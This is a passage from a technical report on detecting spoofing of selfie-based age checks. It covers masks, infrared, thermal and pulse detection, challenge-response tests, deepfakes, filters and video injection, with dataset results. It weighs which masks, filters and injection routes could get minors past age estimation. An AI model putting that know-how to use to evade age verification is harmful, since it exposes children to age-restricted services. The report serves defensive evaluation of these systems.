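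The evidence for age checks has advanced much less. The four standard collections were made for face recognition, and a detector's score on them does not show how it classifies a live 14-year-old or a replayed picture of one. Korshunov and colleagues ended their 2024 presentation by calling for more datasets that include children and matching attacks. A year later, Guest and colleagues said the field still needed to ensure that PAD for age estimation was assessed accurately.

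## Three-dimensional masks, and detection by depth, infrared and pulse

A three-dimensional mask has depth and turns with the wearer's head, so tests for the flatness of paper or glass don't detect it. Detectors have to rely on how a mask differs from living skin in infrared reflection, temperature, movement and the slight colour change that comes with each heartbeat. Several of these differences are easy to measure in a laboratory but hard to measure through a web browser. Nobody appears to have published a test of how masks affect age estimates.

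### Types of mask

The simplest masks are photographs worn over the face. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe paper versions with openings at the eyes and mouth, so the camera records the wearer's own blinks. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) describes masks with a face printed on nylon, which follows the shape of the wearer's head.

Rigid masks are made of resin, plaster or plastic. The better ones copy a particular person from a scan or several photographs, and Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, cite a manufacturing accuracy of about 1.66 millimetres. Flexible silicone masks look the most lifelike. They have hair, freckles and wrinkles and cover the head and chest, according to Robertson, Towler and colleagues (2020), in *Research: Hyper-realistic masks are extremely hard to spot*.

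| Type | Shape | Skin texture | Movement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or fabric | Approximate | Printed | Creases or stretches | Low |
| Rigid | Close to a real face if custom-made | Painted or printed | None | Low for decorative masks, high for custom ones |
| Flexible silicone | Close to a real face | Wrinkles, freckles and hair | Follows large movements better than small ones | From £500 in 2017 |

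The silicone price comes from the University of York (2017). Chen and colleagues put a customised high-fidelity mask at about $2,000, but much of that pays for a likeness to one person. An attack on an age check does not need that likeness, so York's lower price is the better guide here.

### The age an estimator would return

Guest and colleagues list masks as a way to look older or younger, but give no measurements. The following is inferred from how estimators treat other images.

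A paper mask carries a photograph, and recapture hardly changed the age estimates in the 2024 replay experiment. The estimated age should therefore be close to that of the person in the photograph, with some extra error from the curved surface and from the wearer's own eyes in the openings. A custom rigid mask should also give roughly the age of the person it copies, perhaps a little less if the surface lacks fine wrinkles. With a decorative plastic mask, the face detector may find no face, and any age the estimator returns could be almost arbitrary.

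Silicone masks with sculpted wrinkles and age spots probably raise the estimated age most reliably. The University of York reports that such masks change a wearer's apparent age and gender in seconds, and the London School of Economics mentions criminals who passed as a different age. But these reports describe how the wearers looked to people, and age-estimation software may respond to different features. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers, each photographed with and without several masks, would largely settle how the masks affect the software's estimates.

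Masks probably work better for making minors look older than for making adults look like children. A mask can add folds and sagging skin to a teenager's face, but it has to fit over an adult's head, so it can't make the jaw or nose smaller.

### Why tests for flatness fail

A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view. On a real head the nose may be 10 centimetres nearer the camera than the ears, and a mask accurate to 1.66 millimetres reproduces that difference to within about 2%. Movement does not expose the mask either, because its parts shift relative to one another much as a face's do.

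Chen and colleagues tested custom masks on the face-unlock systems of three phone or tablet models from each of four manufacturers, with 30 attempts on each device. Flat attacks all failed. The masks succeeded in 64% of attempts on average, ranging from 37% to 83% depending on the manufacturer. To succeed, a mask had to pass as live and match the enrolled user, so the share that got past attack detection alone was at least as high. These figures don't show how often the masks would get past age checks, because unlocking a phone is a different task with different software.

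### Infrared light and heat

Mask makers match the colour of skin in visible light, but their materials can still reflect more or less light than skin does at wavelengths the eye cannot detect. Near-infrared cameras, which work just beyond visible red and usually have their own small lamp, record this difference. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that compared the forehead's brightness at 685 and 850 nanometres.

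Measuring reflected light at two wavelengths helps because the ratio between the two measurements does not depend on distance. Suppose skin reflects 50% of the light at one wavelength and 60% at the other, while a painted mask reflects 50% at both. The ratios are 1.2 for skin and 1.0 for the mask. If the visitor moves back until only half as much light returns at each wavelength, the ratio stays the same. Short-wave infrared, at still longer wavelengths, gives a stronger contrast because the water in skin absorbs much of it.

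Thermal cameras record the heat a surface emits. A mask is cooler than a face at first, but Chen and colleagues note that it absorbs the wearer's body heat.

*Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (George, Mostaani and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of these sensors. Its dataset, WMCA, contains 1,679 ten-second recordings of 72 people, and 347 of the recordings are bona fide. One consumer device captured colour, depth and near-infrared images, and a small thermal camera meant for smartphones captured the fourth channel. The attacks included 379 recordings of silicone masks, 137 of rigid masks and 71 of paper masks, as well as prints, replays, mannequin heads and disguise glasses. The researchers warmed the masks before recording to make the test harder.

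Their detector runs a network pretrained for face recognition on each channel. Each run condenses the face into 256 numbers, and two small final layers turn the combined 1,024 numbers into one answer. These are the results when the training data included every type of attack:

| Channels | Attacks accepted | Live faces rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale only | 65.7% | 0% | 32.8% |
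| Depth only | 11.8% | 0.3% | 6.0% |
| Near-infrared only | 5.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Thermal only | 3.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Greyscale, depth and near-infrared | 2.1% | 0% | 1.0% |
| All four | 0.6% | 0% | 0.3% |

Depth did fairly well partly because 41% of the attacks were flat prints and replays. Thermal images worked better than any other single type of image, even with warmed masks. The greyscale result makes an ordinary camera look weaker than it is, because George and colleagues left the greyscale part of the network as it was for face recognition and retrained only its last two layers. Another network, using colour images, had an average error of 11.4% on the same test.

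A successor dataset, HQ-WMCA, adds short-wave infrared, as Mostaani, George and colleagues (2020) report in *The High-Quality Wide Multi-Channel Attack (HQ-WMCA) database*. It has 2,904 recordings of 51 people, according to *Cross Modal Focal Loss for RGBD Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021), and its attacks also include makeup, tattoos and wigs.

### Edges and stiff expressions

An ordinary colour camera can still record flaws in the mask. There is often a thin shadow or an abrupt change in colour where the mask's edge meets real skin around the eyes and mouth. The mask's surface may have no pores, or may have the same printed grain as a photograph, and the texture networks used to detect prints and replays can check for both.

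Movement can also help reveal a mask. Jiang and colleagues point out that most mask materials are too stiff to reproduce facial expressions. To measure this, software calculates optical flow, the distance and direction in which each small patch of the image moves between frames. A rigid mask moves as one piece, whereas a smile raises the cheeks, spreads the corners of the mouth and folds the skin beside the eyes, all by different amounts.

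Silicone masks are harder to detect this way because they bend. The Psychonomic Society's *Being fooled (or not) by Hyperrealistic masks* explains that they still transmit subtle movements poorly and cover the wearer's lips, which makes sounds such as "b", "p" and "m" difficult to form. A detector can't check for either sign if the visitor provides only a single selfie.

### Measuring a pulse from video

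Each heartbeat sends a little more blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin darkens very slightly and then recovers. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) measures this change with an ordinary colour camera. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) explains that masks block most of the light that would reach the skin and return, so the signal from a masked face is mostly noise.

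The software first tracks the face and averages the colour of the skin in each frame. The change in any one pixel is too small to separate from the camera's noise. If the noise in different pixels is independent, averaging 10,000 pixels reduces it by a factor of √10,000 = 100. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second becomes a series of 300 numbers, c(0) to c(299), for each colour channel.

A filter then removes frequencies outside the plausible range of heart rates, commonly 0.7 to 4 hertz (Hz), or 42 to 240 beats a minute. This removes slow drifts in the room's light and rapid flicker.

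Finally, the software calculates how much of the remaining variation occurs at each frequency f, where r is the number of frames per second:

P(f) = |Σ c(n) × e^(−2πifn/r)|²

The formula compares the series with a regular wave of frequency f, and P is large when the two rise and fall together. A live face with a pulse of 72 beats a minute should produce a clear peak at 1.2 Hz. If no frequency stands out, that is evidence of a mask.

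### Why two seconds of video are too few

A recording of T seconds can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least about 1/T Hz. This limit is 0.1 Hz, or 6 beats a minute, for a ten-second recording and 0.5 Hz, or 30 beats a minute, for a two-second one. A faster camera does not help, because the limit comes from the length of the recording.

| Length of video | Resolution | Separate frequencies from 0.7 to 4 Hz | Heartbeats at 72 a minute |
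|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1 Hz (6 beats a minute) | 34 | 12 |
| 5 seconds | 0.2 Hz (12 beats a minute) | 17 | 6 |
| 2 seconds | 0.5 Hz (30 beats a minute) | 7 | 2.4 |

Attack detection needs only a convincing peak, not an exact heart rate, but short videos make that harder to find too. If pure noise spreads evenly over the range, each frequency holds on average 3% (1/34) of it in a ten-second video and 14% (1/7) in a two-second one. Chance peaks are therefore larger in the shorter video, and a real one stands out less. Movement is also harder to exclude. If the visitor's head sways at 0.9 Hz while their heart beats at 1.2 Hz, a ten-second video is long enough to resolve the 0.3 Hz difference, but a two-second one is not.

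A detector can avoid this limit by comparing different parts of the face instead of looking for a peak. The pulse has nearly the same shape in the forehead and both cheeks, while the noise differs. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* describes such a method, which needs about one second but is less accurate. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it had average errors of 11.8% and 15.8% on two small mask datasets. Its accuracy barely fell when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, which is unusual among detectors and suggests that a pulse depends less on the particular mask than texture does.

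Pulse measurement can also run on a phone. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPPG*, built a mask detector with only 547,000 parameters that analyses signals from the skin and the background together. Getting a reliable signal is harder. Head movement, poor light and low video quality all disturb it, and a replayed video of a real person may contain a weak pulse. Changing light can even create a false pulse. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Context-Aware Learning for 3D High-Fidelity Mask Face Presentation Attack Detection*, recorded masks under lamps whose brightness varied at the rate of a human heartbeat, and the masks produced clear peaks.

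### Results with colour cameras

Those recordings belong to HiFiMask, the largest of the mask datasets. It contains 54,600 colour videos of 75 people, 25 from each of three skin-tone groups, filmed with seven cameras, most of them in phones. Each person had a transparent, a plaster and a resin mask, for a total of 225 masks. Earlier datasets were far smaller. 3DMAD (2013) has 255 videos of 17 people, and HKBU-MARs V1+ has 180 videos of 12 people.

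Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images, for example a live face and a resin mask of the same person, so that the material was the main difference between them. Their best network had an average error of 2.4% when the training data included all three kinds of mask, but the lowest average error was 10.7% when they left one kind out and tested on it. Transparent masks were the hardest, with errors of at least 22.6%, perhaps because so much of the wearer's real face shows through.

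They also tested colour-only networks on types of WMCA attack absent from training, which allows a comparison with the four-channel detector of George and colleagues:

| Mask type absent from training | Four channels | Colour only, CDCN | Colour only, trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone | 2.5% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| Paper | 0.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Rigid | 0.8% | 30.4% | 17.6% |

The extra sensors clearly helped. The colour figures should be read with caution, though, because the same two networks unexpectedly did worse, with errors of 38% and 31%, when every attack type was in the training data.

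Colour-only detection has since improved a great deal. Jiang and colleagues built a detector that needs only one frame. They started from CLIP, the model pretrained on captioned pictures, and left its weights unchanged. They wrote descriptions of real faces and masks using terms from a general knowledge database, such as pores and mask materials, and trained the detector to match each image to the right description. During training, it also learned to ignore patches, such as background, that matched the wrong description.

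| Detector | Input | Trained and tested on HiFiMask | Trained on 3DMAD, tested on HKBU-MARs | Trained on HiFiMask, tested on HKBU-MARs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN++ | Image | 3.7% | 50.3% | 35.7% |
| FASTEN, which uses movement | Several frames | 2.1% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Detector of Jiang and colleagues | One frame | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.4% |

Much of the gain comes from the text descriptions. When trained on HiFiMask and tested on 3DMAD, CLIP with a plain caption had an average error of 18.1%, compared with 1.0% for the new detector.

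The strongest recent results do not show that a single selfie is enough to catch any mask, and they provide little evidence about the masks that matter most to an age check. HKBU-MARs has only 12 people, and the 2.3% figure varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the HiFiMask test that leaves out transparent masks. HiFiMask has no silicone masks and 3DMAD's masks are hard resin, so neither dataset tests silicone, the material most likely to imitate an older person's skin.

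### What a phone or laptop can measure

Many web checks receive only colour images from a single camera. Some phones have depth sensors and some laptops have infrared cameras for signing in, but a website cannot count on either, and browsers normally pass on only the colour picture. An app has better access to whatever sensors a phone has. Thermal cameras are rare accessories. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* gives cost and complexity as the reasons face recognition still mostly uses ordinary two-dimensional images.

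This leaves texture, edges, movement and the pulse. Movement and pulse need video, and measuring a pulse requires the face to stay still for longer than many visitors will expect a selfie to take. Commercial products often receive less data. The nine detectors that Howard and colleagues tested each received one still image per capture, and a pulse can't be measured from a single image. The vendors all claimed that their products detect highly sophisticated attacks, but the study did not examine that claim.

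Skin reflects sound and short radio waves differently from mask materials, and every phone has the speaker and microphone needed to record echoes of sound. Chen and colleagues trained detectors on such echoes and found that the shape of the face affected the echoes more than the material did. With sound alone, accuracy was 93% for people in the training data but 57%, hardly better than guessing, for people outside it, as every visitor to an age check would be.

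Their solution was to place a sound sensor and a small radar side by side. Both echoes depend on the same facial shape, so scaling them and subtracting one from the other removes much of the shape's effect and leaves more of the difference in material. Accuracy for new people rose to 93.25%, or about one error in 15. Phones and laptops generally lack the radar.

### Masks compared with cheaper attacks

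A minor has little reason to use a realistic mask while a picture on a second phone might work. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues consider mask attacks far less common than photo and video attacks because masks require more skill and better source material. A £500 silicone mask is also hardly one of the easily accessible methods that Ofcom tells services to counter. Testing laboratories make a similar distinction. In *Explaining liveness detection*, Rijo (2026) places paper masks in the basic level of one widely used test and silicone, latex and resin masks in the next.

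Paper and fabric masks cost little, and some leave the wearer's blinks visible. A detector trained only on flat prints and replays could miss these masks. They become more attractive as flat pictures stop working, although makeup and face-altering software are alternatives at a similar price. Almost all of this research concerns adults impersonating other adults, so it doesn't show how often minors try masks.

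## Prompted movements and coloured light as tests of a live response

Most of the detectors described so far are passive. The visitor only has to face the camera, and software looks for traces of paper, glass or silicone. An active check prompts a response and examines it. A site may tell visitors to turn their heads, smile or move closer, or it may flash colours on the screen and measure how the face reflects them. If the system picks the movements or colours at random, a video made beforehand can contain the right response only by luck. Rijo calls this the point of the method.

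Some products combine movement and light. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a check in which visitors move their face into an oval on the screen and then hold still for a series of coloured lights. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, AWS customers can then run an age estimate on a clear frame from the video of the check.

### How a real face changes as it moves

When a head turns, the parts that stick out move further across the image than the rest. If the head turns by an angle θ, a point x centimetres to the side of the axis and z centimetres in front of it moves to

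x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

Suppose the eyes are 6 centimetres apart, the tip of the nose is 3 centimetres in front of them, and the head turns by 30 degrees about a vertical line midway between the eyes. These are the sideways positions in centimetres, ignoring perspective:

| | One eye | Tip of the nose | Other eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Live head, turned | −2.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
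| Flat photograph, turned | −2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

On the live face, the nose ends up 1.1 centimetres from one eye and 4.1 from the other. In the photograph, the face becomes narrower but the nose stays in the middle. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) describes a method that reconstructs the shape of the face from landmarks such as the eyes and nose, which must be located accurately in several views. Viewed from the side, a flat picture shrinks to a line, while a real face keeps its shape.

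Moving the phone closer to the face exposes a flat picture because an object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance. Suppose the nose is 10 centimetres nearer the camera than the ears. When the phone is 50 centimetres from the nose, it is 60 from the ears, so the camera magnifies the nose 60/50 = 1.2 times as much as the ears. At 20 centimetres from the nose, the ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. A flat picture grows by the same factor everywhere, so its proportions don't change.

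Expressions provide less evidence of a face's three-dimensional shape, because a flat video of someone smiling shows the same raised cheeks as a live face. A request to smile therefore helps detect videos mainly when the visitor could not have predicted it.

### What the software has to verify

Detecting movement is not enough, since anyone can tilt a photograph. AWS describes a design for banks in which the software checks that the image contains exactly one face, that the face is central and at the right distance, that the nose reaches a randomly placed target, and that the head rotates like a solid object. In *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), the visitor moves their head to steer a dot into a circle. The software places the circle on the side opposite the direction the head is pointing, so nobody can pass by keeping still.

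An age check also has to establish that the face that moved is the one whose age is estimated. Otherwise, one person could perform the movement while the system estimates another person's age. To prevent this, the system can take the picture for age estimation from the video of the movement, or compare the face across frames. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) compares frames using an identity tracker that starts from the first usable frame.

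### Coloured light, step by step

Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2021), in *Aurora Guard*, describe a light check that needs only a screen and an ordinary front camera. It works as follows:

1. The system chooses a random sequence of colours and brightness levels.
2. The screen shows them in turn while the camera records the face.
3. Software aligns successive frames, so that a given pixel always shows the same spot of skin.
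4. It subtracts each frame from the next, which removes the light of the room.
5. A neural network uses the differences to assess whether the surface has the shape and material of a live face. A separate branch of the network estimates which changes of light the screen produced.
6. The visitor passes if more than half of the differences look live and the estimated sequence matches the one the screen displayed.

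The subtraction works because the brightness of a matt surface such as skin is approximately

brightness = ρ × (a + s × cos φ)

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, a is the light of the room, s is the light from the screen, and φ is the angle at which the surface is turned away from the screen. Subtracting two frames cancels a. Dividing the result by the change in s leaves ρ × cos φ, which depends only on the material and the shape. With ρ = 0.5, a = 100 and a screen that dims from 60 to 20, two spots on a face would give these values:

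| Spot | Bright screen | Dim screen | Difference | Difference ÷ 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead, facing the screen (cos φ = 1) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Side of the cheek, turned 60° away (cos φ = 0.5) | 65 | 55 | 10 | 0.25 |

A brighter lamp that raised a to 140 would add 20 to all four brightness values and leave the differences unchanged. On a sheet of paper, φ is nearly the same everywhere, so the differences follow the printed light and dark areas instead of the curves of a head lit from the front.

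The colour and shading checks stop different attacks. A printed photograph reflects the screen's colours in the right order, so only the shading can reveal that it is flat. A high-quality recording of someone's earlier light check contains true reflections from a real face and may pass the shape test, but its colours follow an old sequence. Zhang and colleagues added the sequence comparison to detect such recordings.

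They trained and tested the system on 12,000 videos of 200 people, each about three seconds long. Its average error was 1.9%, compared with 3.0% for the 2018 depth and pulse network, which they trained on the same videos. When they printed or replayed the attacks from two older datasets, the system accepted 0.02% and 0.75% of them. They could not measure wrongful rejections on those datasets, because that would have required shining the light on the original volunteers in person.

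A third comparison, used in *Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), is timing. Screens and cameras both work through a picture line by line, so if the screen shows a band of a different colour, its reflection should appear in a predictable part of the camera's frame. A late response appears in the wrong part. For a screen that redraws 60 times a second, the tolerance is under 1/480 of a second, or about two milliseconds. In a separate test of face shape, the system accepted none of 3,000 replayed video frames and rejected 75 of 3,000 genuine frames.

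The timing test works only if the attacker does not control the device. Tang and colleagues intended it for cash machines and door locks, and advise against using it on smartphones whose integrity nobody can guarantee. Most age checks run on such phones. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that a silicone mask may pass, since it has the right shape and reflects light without delay.

### The arithmetic of unpredictability

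If a check has n steps and the system chooses each step independently from k options, there are kⁿ possible sequences. With 4 colours and 6 steps, that makes 4⁶ = 4,096, so a clip recorded beforehand matches by chance once in 4,096 tries. Small changes in the design make a large difference:

| Design | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| The same prompt every time | 1 |
| 4 colours, each shown once in random order | 24 |
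| 3 head movements, each in one of 4 directions | 64 |
| 6 steps, 4 colours, never the same colour twice in a row | 972 |
| 6 steps, 4 colours | 4,096 |
| 10 steps, 8 colours | 1,073,741,824 |

A fixed prompt gives no such protection, because one suitable recording passes every time. The last row is Tang and colleagues' example.

Tolerating mistakes reduces the protection. A camera may misread a colour in poor light, so a service might accept five correct steps out of six. Besides the exact sequence, 6 × 3 = 18 others would then pass, and the chance of a match would rise from 1 in 4,096 to 19 in 4,096, or about 1 in 216. Retries also increase the chance of a match. Someone with 100 attempts at the strict version, each with a new sequence, would have a 2.4% chance of at least one match. A service therefore needs to limit attempts, and to choose a new sequence each time so that nobody can record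 the right response in advance.

### Sources that respond in real time

These odds apply only to responses prepared before the request. A person wearing a mask can turn left when told to, and software that replaces a face in live video can follow the movements of the person in front of the camera. Having 4,096 possible sequences instead of one gives no extra protection against either attack.

A strict time limit would help, but people need seconds to follow an instruction, and how long they take varies a great deal. Tang and colleagues argue that a computer can produce a false response faster than an honest person can move. Firc and colleagues found that genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to begin a requested action correctly, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds in sessions with two face-replacement programs, which leaves little room for a deadline.

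Movement can still make a live forgery easier to detect, because generated faces tend to show more flaws at unusual angles. Firc and colleagues recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks with six volunteers, and scored each session with a passive deepfake detector. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random attack scores higher for suspicion than a random genuine session. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when averaged over the prompted actions. Part of that gain may come from having more video to average, since the still segment lasted only two seconds and the researchers did not test a longer one.

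The choice of action seemed to matter, although six volunteers are too few for a firm ranking. Detection had an AUC of 0.927 against one program and 0.943 against the other when volunteers moved their heads, compared with 0.847 and 0.910 when they held still. Facial expressions did not clearly improve detection. Covering part of the face with a hand made detection worse against one program, whose settings allowed for objects in front of the face, so a prompt that exposed forgeries a few years ago may no longer work.

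Coloured light requires a faster and more detailed response than a prompted movement. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, change the light from a computer display during a video call and measure whether the appearance of the other person's face changes as expected. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) looks for the reflection of a displayed pattern in the person's eyes. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that a commercial product based on screen light passed an independent laboratory's injection test in 2025.

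### Time and wrongful rejections

The best public comparison of active and passive products comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested both kinds with about 660 volunteers. The six active systems took 22 to nearly 40 seconds on average, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, and between 70% and 92% of users were satisfied. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median active system passed only 85% of genuine users and the worst passed 41%, while the median passive system passed all of them. But the testers gave the passive systems pictures they had already taken, whereas people had to use the active systems on a phone, so the comparison favours the passive systems.

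The department's 2026 results are better for both kinds. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for the one passive system that met every requirement and for an active system that did the same:

| | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| Passive | under 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |

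The times are not directly comparable, because the first covers the whole transaction and the second only the software's running time. The passive system was also not typical. Three of the six active systems met the limit on accepted attacks, compared with one of the twelve passive systems. A service that switched to a passive check to save its visitors 20 seconds could easily end up with weaker protection.

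The coloured lights take up a small part of the total check time. AWS reports in *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness launches accuracy improvements and new challenge setting* (2025) that leaving them out saves three seconds, but that movement and light together remain the more accurate setting.

Evidence on how many people abandon active checks is poor. Biometric Update's *ID R&D argues for passive liveness detection in new white paper* describes a company whose completion rate for new customers rose from 60% to over 95% after it replaced an active check with a passive one. But the figure comes from a seller of passive checks and covers only one company, and other parts of the application may have changed too.

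In Biometric Update's *Yoti improves liveness detection pass rates*, the age estimation company reports that its passive check on phones passed 92% of people at the first attempt and 97% within three. If failures were independent, only 0.08³ = 0.05% of people would have failed all three attempts, not 3%. Some people presumably gave up early, but the gap suggests that the same faces, phones or rooms fail repeatedly.

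### Lighting, skin tone, age and disability

Bright surroundings weaken a light check, even though subtraction cancels the room's light in theory. A camera shortens its exposure in strong light, so it records less of the screen's light, which becomes harder to separate from the camera's noise. Zhang and colleagues say their system works well in light below 800 lux. Office lighting is typically around 500 lux, and daylight can be many times brighter than 800. AWS warns that sunlight may increase wrongful rejections. Tang and colleagues found sunlight a minor problem as long as the camera did not face the sun, perhaps because their volunteers held the phone only about 20 centimetres away. Their method was 99.8% accurate in a steadily lit room and 97.3% accurate for people walking outside at night.

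Darker skin reflects less light, so ρ in the formula is smaller and the camera receives a weaker signal, which could make light checks less reliable for people with dark skin. The earlier Homeland Security test found no consistent differences by skin tone, race or gender, but it covered active systems in general, so it does not settle the question for coloured light. It did find a difference by age, with active systems failing 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. In an age check, the adults who most clearly look old enough are therefore the most likely to fail the liveness test.

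There seem to be no studies measuring how well these tests work for disabled users. Didit's *Active vs. Passive Liveness Detection*, a seller's guide, says people with disabilities may struggle with prompted actions, but gives no figures. A blind visitor cannot follow a dot on the screen, and someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile on request. Flashing light can also trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, websites should not flash more than three times a second unless the flashes are small or faint. Zhang and colleagues changed the light with every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, so a website that copied their design would have to check its flashes against that limit.

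## Deepfakes, face filters and injected video

A deepfake is an image or video in which software has replaced, generated or altered a face. It can follow a visitor's movements in real time, so asking the visitor to turn their head may not stop it. Showing a deepfake to the camera on a screen is a presentation attack, while substituting it for the camera's data is an injection attack, which involves no paper, glass or silicone for PAD to detect. Developers of age checks can respond by verifying that the image came from a real camera or by looking for signs that software generated or altered it. They disagree about which method to trust more.

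### Replaced, generated and altered faces

Face replacement, which *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) calls identity swapping, puts another person's face over the visitor's in every frame. The inserted face follows the visitor's movements, so blinks, smiles and turns come at the right moments. The age estimator should return roughly the age of the inserted face. But many programs leave the hair, ears and neck unchanged, which may pull the estimate towards the visitor's real age. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) describes an estimator, MiVOLO, that analyses the body as well as the face, so it has some evidence that face replacement does not change.

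A synthetic face is generated entirely by a program trained on large collections of photographs. It does not belong to any real person, and its apparent age is whatever the program has produced. Other software can animate the still image with a real person's head movements and expressions. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) calls the result an avatar deepfake.

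Ageing filters keep the visitor's own face but add signs of age, such as deeper folds, rougher skin and greyer hair. De-ageing filters reduce these signs. Both keep the visitor's own movements. Researchers have trained some of these filters by adjusting them until an age estimator returned the intended age, so they very likely have some effect on age checks. Software can also shrink a jaw or round a cheek, which no mask can do to an adult's head, so filters suit adults who pose as children better than masks do.

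A buffer gives some protection against a weak filter but none against face replacement. Suppose a site requires an estimate of at least 25 and a filter adds nine years to every estimate. A visitor who would be estimated at 14 without the filter is estimated at 23 and goes to the fallback, while one who would be estimated at 17 is estimated at 26 and enters. If they replace their faces with a 35-year-old's, both enter. The nine-year figure is invented, because nobody seems to have published measurements of how much common filters shift the estimates of commercial age checks.

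### From the scene to the server

A camera's sensor converts light into data, which the camera's software and the operating system pass to a browser or an app. The browser or app often sends the data to a server for PAD and age estimation. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the data somewhere along this path, before the software extracts features from the face. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard on the subject, notes that the attacker needs partial control of the device. Visitors to an online age check nearly always have this control, because they use their own phones and computers with nobody watching.

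Video can change after the sensor without anyone intending an attack. Many phones smooth skin automatically, and some people leave a video-call filter on without thinking. The draft defines an injection attack as an action meant to interfere with the system. Like the definition of a presentation attack, this depends on intent, but software can detect only the change.

Consider a 15-year-old who has a video in which a 35-year-old's face replaces her own. The same file leaves different evidence depending on how it reaches the age check:

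| Evidence | Shown on a second screen | In place of the camera's data |
|---|---|---|
| Moiré, glare and a second round of blur | Usually present | Absent |
| Flaws left by the face-replacement software | Present, but blurred by recapture | Present at full quality |
| Image data from the device's own camera | Yes | No |

An injected video isn't refilmed by a camera, so it lacks the moiré and extra loss of skin detail that filming a screen adds. A detector trained on prints and replays learns to treat a clean image as a sign of a live face, so it may rate a sharp injected video as more genuine than a real selfie taken in a dark bedroom.

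Better screen detection may encourage injection. Kévin Carta, who directs the French testing laboratory CLR Labs, said in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that attackers have a motive to bypass the camera because good liveness detection easily recognises a deepfake on a screen. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) reports that one form of injection succeeded against nine of ten services that estimate age from a selfie.

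### Authenticated capture and device attestation

Authenticated capture is meant to detect replaced image data, whatever the image shows. The server sends the device a random number. The device digitally signs that number and the image together, using a secret key stored in a protected part of the device, and the server verifies the signature. If anyone changes even one pixel after signing, the signature no longer matches. A signed image from an earlier session was signed with a different random number, so the server can reject that too.

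In device attestation, the device's hardware uses a similar signature to confirm that the operating system and the app are the versions their makers released. This makes tampering harder to hide, but it does not by itself prove that the picture shows what was in front of the lens.

The main limit of a signature is that it protects data only after signing. If an app signs the image, the signature cannot show whether the data was altered or replaced before it reached the app. Signing inside the camera would protect most of that earlier stage. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, and many webcams and built-in sensors have no such protection. A site that refused every device without it would turn away many honest adults.

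Authenticated capture still needs PAD, because a 15-year-old can point a certified camera at a screen showing a deepfake. Even perfect authentication would accept the resulting image, since a certified camera did take it.

### Detecting an altered camera source

Without a signature, a website can still look for signs that the images do not come from a physical camera. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, built a detector that examines how the video source behaves rather than what the picture shows. They trained and tested it on 32,812 browser sessions from a face recognition service, including 2,812 attacks. It distinguished injected sessions from genuine ones fairly well, with an area under the curve above 0.9, but catching nearly all the attacks meant rejecting most honest users.

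The first two columns below give their error rates. The other two apply those rates to a hypothetical 100,000 visitors, 1,000 of whom inject a video.

| Injected sessions missed | Genuine sessions rejected | Attacks stopped | Honest visitors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 900 | 14,454 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 990 | 67,617 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 999 | 90,783 |

At the most lenient setting, which Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call balanced, the detector would reject 16 honest visitors for every attack it stopped. Its rejection rate of one in seven hardly supports their claim that it can run as a first filter without much effect on users. They report that more training data noticeably improved the results, and suggest keeping the check lenient and leaving the remaining attacks to other defences.

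All the researchers work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that develops remote identity checks. They had no obvious reason to publish unflattering figures, which makes the high rejection rates more credible. However, they tested only one family of injection attacks and assumed that few attackers would try to deceive the detector itself.

### Challenges and live forgeries

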